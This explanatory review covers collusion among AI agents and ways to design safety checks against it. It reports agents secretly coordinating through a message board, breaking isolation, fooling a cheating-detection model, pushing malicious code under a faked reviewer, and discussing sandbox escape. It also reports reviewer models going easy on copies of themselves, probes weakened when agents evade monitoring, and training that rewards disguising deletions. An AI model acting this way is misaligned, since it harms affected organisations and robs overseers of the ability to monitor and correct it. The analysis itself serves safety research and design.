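| Automatic check of the flag | Yes | It would have accepted a flag obtained by cheating |
| Model that reads transcripts for cheating | No | The agents believed in it and tried to fool it |
| Filters against dangerous hacking | No, OpenAI had turned them off | – |
| Model that monitors agents' written reasoning | No, it did not run on these tests | – |
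| Model that reviews risky tool calls | No, OpenAI uses it in its products | – |
| General security monitoring | Yes | It raised alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19 |

The agents colluded in the sense used here, because together they defeated the isolation OpenAI had imposed on them. They also tried to collude against a model that would judge how they had worked. But there was no safety agent for them to outwit or win over.

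The isolation was meant to constrain the agents from outside, but it relied on a shared service with flaws that the agents were the first to discover.

People had chances to stop this earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed activity on an earlier message board that agents had built during training. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using such a board, and decided they didn't need to stop it. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service after an outage, which erased the messages, but the leaders handling the incident hadn't understood what the board meant. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents had a new board the next day. A safety agent that refers doubtful cases to people depends on those people recognising the problem.

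### Would a safety agent have caught them?

OpenAI later ran two of the missing checks on records of the incident. The first is a model in its coding product, Codex, that reviews risky tool calls and either blocks them or asks the user. It is close to a safety agent as defined here. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript OpenAI tested. The second check reads agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI says it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

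Both results favor safety agents, but a replay is an easier test than live use. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for either model. The second result is for the version in use in August, which may have benefited from hindsight. Recorded agents also can't react to a block by looking for another way through and telling each other what worked, as live agents would have. If a safety agent misses only 1% of violations, 700 agents each make one attempt, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 99.9%. The other agents could then copy it.

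OpenAI also tested its models on ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions from its products, which encourage agents to stay within bounds. Their tendency to break into systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold. That is a far larger effect than the ban had in the Cournot market, perhaps because a break-in is easier to recognise as a violation. OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so the instructions may account for only part of the drop. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the agents in this test had hundreds of others urging them on.

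All of these figures come from OpenAI alone. The effectiveness of its safeguards was outside the scope of the independent investigation.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI trains its models to split large jobs among subagents, which communicate through a collaboration tool. It believes this taught them to look for other agents even when the tool was unavailable. In its training records, OpenAI found rare cases in which an agent left a note in a shared system, often as a reminder to itself, and other agents found the note and realised that they were not the only ones there. On May 12, for instance, an agent left a message asking whether anybody had a file that was missing from its task.

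Training then reinforced the habit. During one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common. By July, the model had in effect been practising this behaviour. Tacit collusion can develop this way without a plan, though these agents soon made an explicit one.

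The explanation fits the evidence, but OpenAI hasn't isolated the cause. Training had also made this model unusually persistent and rewarded some kinds of cheating, and agents given more room to reason were more likely to end up on the board. OpenAI would have to train similar models with and without the collaboration tool to separate these influences. An OpenAI researcher suggested the same explanation to Wijk and colleagues, who had agreed not to investigate training. If the explanation is right, a safety agent that had learned teamwork in the same way might also be too ready to believe what a task agent tells it.

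### A model reviewing agents like itself

The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, more than people could read in that time, so the investigators used agents for most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

These reviewers often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description. The first reviewer did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second reviewer thought the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

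This is a real case of lenient checking by a model whose own copies were among the suspects. It doesn't show that the model favoured its copies, because nobody gave the same transcripts to an unrelated model. The investigators saw no sign that the reviewers were lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

The reviewers' mistakes also affect what is known about the incident. Wijk and colleagues traced the great majority of board messages to agents in their dataset, so the size of the group is fairly secure. The findings on motives and deception rely much more on the reviewers' judgement. The investigators suspect that the reviewers may have made the agents look more honest or better coordinated than they were. They also couldn't run the research model themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they note every removal that was important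 to their conclusions.

### Agents that left help for later runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models at hacking challenges on simulated networks. In ten of the attempts, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

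One Mythos 5 agent posted public offers to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left behind accounts and instructions for using them, which agents in later runs found and used. Nobody had connected these runs, and an agent in one had no memory of another, but agents could still use help left in a public place. The agent that left the accounts had no way to make later agents help it in return.

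Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) involved unauthorised action. Some of the later agents built on what an earlier one had left, so the nine runs weren't independent, and the percentage is a poor guide to how often an agent starting fresh would do the same. Some prompts also mistakenly made the challenge look impossible, but that can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because it also occurred in some runs where the challenge could be solved as intended.

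As at OpenAI, the agents weren't getting past a safety agent. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off the developers' filters, and it had no monitor watching the runs live. Willison (2026) found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. According to AISI's technical report, which he quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

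In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented a second reviewer to vouch for it. A human maintainer stopped the attempt by refusing the code. To the maintainer, this would have looked like two parties agreeing, but one agent was acting alone, so it was deception and not collusion. The case also shows a weakness of the two-person rule, which depends on somebody having confirmed that the second person exists.

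### A public wiki, and a campaign run by people

*OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* describes another case, in which OpenAI agents using 3,700 different names posted on a public German wiki over six weeks. They shared test answers and ideas for getting out of the restricted environment where OpenAI had placed them. One agent could have used several names, so 3,700 isn't a count of agents. The researchers who pieced the posts together say they don't fully understand what the agents did.

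In all of these cases, the agents began cooperating by themselves. An espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was misuse rather than collusion, because the agents were carrying out somebody else's plan. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. AI agents did most of the work, but people chose the targets and divided the attack into small jobs that looked harmless one at a time. A safety agent that judged each job separately could have missed the attack, just as ORBIT's monitors failed to stop two agents from planting a flaw in separate pieces.

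## Which designs make collusion harder?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a problem, could communicate, were in contact for days, and weren't watched closely enough to be stopped. Collusion needs these conditions, and designers can try to remove each one. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) considered how the methods that authorities use against cartels and corrupt officials would look for AI agents. Their paper is conceptual, so most of the evidence on whether the methods work must come from elsewhere.

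### Separate rewards and separate models

In the booking example, a safety agent that gets no reward when the service comes back gains nothing from the deletion. This is easy to arrange, but the safety agent may then block too much, because stalled work no longer counts against it. Penalizing false alarms corrects this, but someone then has to determine which alarms were false.

Idowu and colleagues apply the same principle to a company's staff. The team that tunes the task agents for performance shouldn't set the thresholds for detecting collusion. Otherwise, a team under pressure to finish more jobs could make the safety agent more lenient.

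There is little direct evidence that separate rewards make collusion harder. Claude agents with conflicting jobs on a shared codebase sabotaged one another despite their common origin, but the newer agents soon agreed on truces.

A safety agent from another model family is less likely to mistake the live table for a test copy just because the task agent did. It isn't clear whether it is also less likely to collude. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of pricing by language models in which larger and more diverse groups colluded less, whereas mixing models made no clear difference in the two-firm Cournot market. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that the leading models share much of their training data, so the two agents would still make some of the same errors. The company would also have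 to send its data to a second developer and might have to accept a weaker checker.

### Bengio's guard without goals

A safety agent with its own reward still has a goal, and a task agent might find a way to serve that goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guard with no goals, called Scientist AI. One part of the system generates theories that could explain the data it has seen. The other answers questions by estimating probabilities under those theories.

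If the system were used as a guard in the booking example, it would estimate how likely the command is to destroy live records. Other software would compare the estimate with a limit people had set. If the estimate were 40% and the limit were 1%, the command wouldn't run.

Several features of the design should make the guard hard to collude with. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, explains that training today's assistants to please teaches them to care about the consequences of what they write. The Claude judges had this problem when they gave false labels because of how the labels would be used. LawZero would never train its predictor to act or to please anyone. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio adds that the guard would keep no memory, so it couldn't return a favour. It would also treat statements as observations rather than truths. If the task agent wrote that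 the table was a test copy, the guard would conclude only that the agent had written this.

The guard can also make its predictions about an imagined world in which it has no influence, which is meant to prevent it from steering events through its forecasts. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act. They want to limit the last two while making the system as intelligent as possible.

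The proposal assumes that training won't produce a hidden agent by accident. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a mathematical safety case for this. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. LawZero argues that such patterns are rare among the predictors training might start from, and that nothing in training directly rewards them. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio similarly argues that predictors with goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors.

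Rarity alone wouldn't prevent collusion, because training can find very rare solutions if it rewards them. The assumption about rewards therefore matters most, and a company could easily violate it. For example, if the company adjusted the guard after customers complained about interrupted work, it would reward the guard for low estimates of harm.

Companies want agents, and a predictor can't repair a booking service, but Bengio argues in an interview with Robert Wiblin that it can guard the agents companies already have, since preventing a harmful action only requires predicting the harm. He expects that the predictor might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. If it can't tell whether the table is live, the company has to choose between risking a missed harm and risking a false alarm.

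The design also deals only with the guard's part in collusion. Task agents could still plan together to deceive the guard, and the safety case covers dangers that arise within the predictor, not false evidence from outside.

### Closed channels

Suppose three task agents share the booking repair. The company could replace their free-form messages with a short form where each agent reports only the files it has changed and whether its tests passed. This would make it harder for the agents to agree on a false account to give the safety agent.

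Regulators have used the same idea. Idowu and colleagues describe a case in which the European Commission found that container shipping companies were signalling future price rises through public announcements. The Commission made them stop publishing prices they had not committed to charging, but did not fine them.

The results with AI agents are less encouraging. Anthropic's simulated sellers matched prices without exchanging messages, and OpenAI's agents built their own communication channel when they weren't supposed to have one.

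Closing communication channels between agents also makes legitimate teamwork harder, and it can prevent agents from reporting each other. The OpenAI agents had no obvious way to alert a person. A company that restricts messages between task agents should therefore give each agent a way to contact a person directly.

### Rotating the checkers

Public agencies rotate inspectors because, after long contact, inspectors can adopt the outlook of the people they inspect. Idowu and colleagues suggest rotating AI checkers, their model versions and the agents they work with.

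Rotating safety agents would change very little in many cases. An agent that starts each session with no memory already carries nothing over from earlier sessions, and replacing it with another copy of the same model leaves any blind spot in place. Rotation matters more if the safety agent keeps notes or continues to learn from its contact with particular task agents.

Rotating among different models as the checker could help, but it depends on when the checker changes. Suppose a company has four checkers, and one of them would always allow the deletion of the booking table. If the company assigns one checker at random to each job, the deletion gets through in 25% of jobs. If it picks a new checker at random for each attempt, a task agent that tries three times has a 58% chance of reaching the lenient one. The company should either keep one checker for the whole job or make any checker's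 block binding on the others.

Rotation can also make slow plans harder to see, because each new checker has only part of the history. A shared log would fix this, as long as the task agents can't write to it. The company would need to clear other shared storage, since agents in the UK AI Security Institute's tests used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

### Fines, confessions and audits

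Many human methods rely on people having money or a career to lose. The table shows what remains of each for an AI agent.

| Method | Why it works on people | What remains for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | They want to keep their money | A penalty in training, or a loss that its instructions tell it to avoid |
| Ban | They lose their income | Loss of a permission, which works whether or not the agent minds |
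| Leniency for the first to confess | Confessing avoids a large fine | Very little, unless it already faces a penalty |
| Reward for reporting others | They gain money | A reward in training, or an instruction to report |
| Audit | They fear discovery | Discovery itself, and a chance to repair the damage |

Penalties can work well while an agent is still learning. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment with pricing programs that received a penalty for charging more than the market average. Collusion fell sharply toward zero as the penalty increased. Once training is over, a model no longer learns from penalties, so they can work only through the model's instructions, as they did in the Cournot market.

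A developer can get around a ban on a model by releasing a slightly altered copy under a new name, with a clean record. The company would be safer attaching the restriction to the job, so that no agent repairing the booking service can delete tables, whatever model it runs on.

Offering leniency to firms that confess has worked well against cartels. The first firm to confess gains the most, so none can be sure that the others will stay quiet. The truck maker MAN, for example, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission, which fined the cartel €2.93 billion in total. A company could similarly reward the first task agent to report a plan to delete the bookings.

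Idowu and colleagues list several ways this could go wrong. Agents might file false reports against each other, take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards, or retaliate against those that report. An agent might also have learned to collude without any internal representation of collusion, so it would have nothing to confess. In the booking example, false reports are the easiest problem to handle, because software can check whether the table is live and whether an agent proposed to delete it. False reports about a vague understanding between two agents would be much harder to detect.

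Under one proposal for pricing programs, the platform promises to make up the lost revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but only if the other sellers punish it with cuts of their own. In theory, each seller then has a reason to cut first, and prices fall without the platform ever having to pay. This design also avoids the need to judge reports.

Audits carry over best because they don't depend on an agent's goals. Idowu and colleagues recommend choosing some cases at random, so that agents can't learn which ones will be checked. Audits are good at exposing repeated violations, but they are poor at preventing a single disaster. If a company audits 5% of the actions its safety agent allows, and task agents get 40 forbidden deletions past it, there is an 87% chance that an audit catches at least one. A single forbidden deletion has only a 5% chance of being audited, and the audit would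 happen after the data are gone.

### Detecting collusion from inside the models

An audit of messages and tool calls can miss an agreement that the agents never state plainly. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of collusion in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes.

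The Oxford-led team trained a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the activations of colluding agents from those of honest ones. The probe scores each agent, and the team combines the scores for the group in two ways. One method takes the highest score. The other compares the two highest scores with the two lowest, since two colluders should score higher than two honest agents. A third method doesn't use the scores and instead measures how similarly the agents represent their shared conversation.

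The test set, NARCBench, has three parts. In the first, which supplied the training data, four agents vote on a decision in 50 scenarios, with and without two of them colluding. The second has 72 runs of six other kinds of task, such as code review and stock trading. In the third, two agents play 20 rounds of blackjack in which one counts cards and secretly tells the other when to bet more, plus 20 honest rounds for comparison.

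The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the committee votes, every model reached 1.00. On blackjack, the best method for each of four open models reached 0.99 to 1.00. A text monitor did badly on blackjack. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every run, including the honest ones, when told to look for suspicious behaviour.

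The second part was harder. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest runs, the best method caught only 38% of the colluding ones. That figure is rough because there were only 36 honest runs.

In all these tests, the researchers had told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues also tried the probes on pairs of agents that approved or rejected each other's work without any such instruction. A bug limited the length of the agents' messages, so they couldn't check the work properly, but they often approved it anyway. The best of the five methods reached an AUROC of only 0.73, and three did no better than guessing. The researchers acknowledge that some of these approvals may have been lenient checking or poor judgement rather than collusion.

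Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, suspected that the probes were mostly detecting the instruction to collude. They ran 2,500 committee discussions and added agents that received the same instruction but refused it. The Oxford method couldn't tell the refusers from the colluders (0.46). Mohsin and Rahman's best probe separated them perfectly, but its score fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model read.

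They also scored each discussion before the vote. After the vote, a rule that only checks whether anyone voted for the colluders' option reaches 0.99 without using any model's internals. The table shows how many attempts each detector caught before the vote, with false alarms in 1% of the discussions without collusion.

| Detector | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Oxford method, retrained on the new discussions | 6% |
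| Best language model reading the conversation | 25% |
| Best probe, which mostly detects the instruction | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents that chose freely whether to collude | 45% |

In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's option before the vote, so the text monitors had little evidence to analyze.

A probe that detects the instruction could still be useful when a company can't see the instruction, for example if hostile text has hijacked a task agent. Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into some models without mentioning it in any prompt, and the same probe identified those agents almost perfectly (0.995). But at its usual threshold, the probe also flagged 21% to 28% of the runs without that goal, so it would need recalibrating.

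For collusion that agents choose themselves, the 45% figure is more relevant. If ten jobs in 1,000 involved collusion, that probe would catch four or five of them and raise about ten false alarms. Agents can also make detection harder. When the researchers warned the agents that somebody was monitoring their internal state, one version of the best probe caught 71% of attempts instead of 87%. When they also told the colluders to evade the monitoring, the figure fell to 55%, although resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

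Probes need access to a model's internals. Anthropic could use them on Claude, but a company that only rents access to Claude could not.

### Combining layers

Outside enforcement works even if nobody discovers that the agents have an agreement. If the booking agent's database account has no permission to delete tables, a deletion fails even when every agent, including the safety agent, has agreed to it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that checks based on language models can only make a violation less likely, while fixed rules can guarantee that specific requirements are met. Jing's operating-system sandbox stopped most of the violations that the other checks had missed.

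The drawback is that a legitimate deletion then needs a person. Some rules can't be enforced perfectly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which is which. An algorithm can do this for "never delete this table", but nobody has one for "never harm a customer".

Companies therefore need several kinds of check, and Bensalem and colleagues argue that each should come with a stated probability. They propose three layers because the necessary information becomes available at different times. In the booking example, the first layer would check the plan against the user's request and the constitution. The second would check the state of the database, including whether the table is live. The third would monitor the command as it runs and stop it if it exceeded set limits.

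If the layers keep their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

P(all three hold) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If the three layers succeed in 99%, 98% and 97% of jobs, the system is safe in at least 94% of jobs, however their failures are related. A company can get an exact figure by multiplying the first layer's success rate by the second's in jobs where the first held, and then by the third's in jobs where both held.

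The total is lower than any single layer's figure because each layer guarantees something different and all three guarantees have to hold. Protecting against collusion requires several layers that can each stop the same deletion. A deletion then gets through only if all of them miss it, so the overall miss rate can't exceed that of the best layer. If the safety agent misses 10% of forbidden deletions and the database permissions are wrong for 1% of them, at most 1% get through, even when the task agents persuade the safety agent to approve every deletion. This protection would weaken if the agents could find out which tables had the wrong permissions and target those.

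The stated probabilities are also hard to establish. Bensalem and colleagues note that a company would have to remeasure them whenever it changed the model, and that the steps of an agent's work aren't independent, so standard statistical methods don't apply. Their framework covers only a single agent. For groups, they suggest adding a layer that traces every instruction back to a verified person. Such a layer would probably have rejected the "GO" that one OpenAI agent accepted from another as authorisation.

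### When training teaches agents to hide

The most serious objection to using one model to check another is that the grader's penalties may teach the task agent to hide its violations. Anderson expects the same pressure to push agents to communicate in ways that no monitor can read.

Suppose a task agent gets 1 point for restoring the booking service and loses 5 points if the grader finds a forbidden deletion. An honest repair restores the service in 60% of attempts, while a deletion always does. The grader detects 80% of open deletions but only 5% of disguised ones.

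| What the agent does | Average reward with the grader's penalty | Average reward without it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the records honestly | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Deletes the table openly | −3.00 | 1.00 |
| Deletes the table and disguises it | 0.75 | 1.00 |

With the penalty, the disguised deletion scores best, so training favours it. Doubling the penalty to 10 would lower its reward to 0.50, and honesty would score higher. But if the agent learned to disguise deletions so well that the grader detected only 1% of them, the reward would rise to 0.90. If the grader is also learning and shares in the reward for finished jobs, the agent and grader could collude.

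Rose and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which simple forms of hidden communication emerged from badly designed training incentives, without anyone asking for them. Mohsin and Rahman cite the same study as a case of agents colluding after training against an overseer.

One design keeps the safety agent's verdicts out of the task agent's training and uses them only to block actions in real work. In the example, the task agent would then have no reason to disguise a deletion, and the safety agent would still catch 80% of undisguised deletions. But the verdicts would also no longer give the task agent a reason to stop proposing deletions.

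Keeping the safety agent's verdicts out of the task agent's reward is also difficult. If the safety agent is active during training and blocks a deletion, the job fails and the reward falls, which penalizes the task agent for getting caught just as a grader would. Developers create the same pressure to avoid getting caught if they train several models and keep the one with the fewest blocks. Anderson warns that this pressure can arise unintentionally.

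Developers could base the reward on outcomes rather than a model's judgment. If software checks whether every booking still exists at the end of the job, disguising a deletion to fool a model doesn't help the agent. This works only for harms that software can measure. For other harms, developers could train with one grader and keep a second, unrelated checker out of training. If the grader finds that violations have fallen from 10% to 1% of jobs, but the checker still finds them in 8%, the agent has mostly learned to hide them from the grader.

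Developers may also be able to remove the training that taught the agent to misbehave. Anderson describes how Claude began lying and forming illegal cartels in a simulated business competition. Anthropic traced this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. When it left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.
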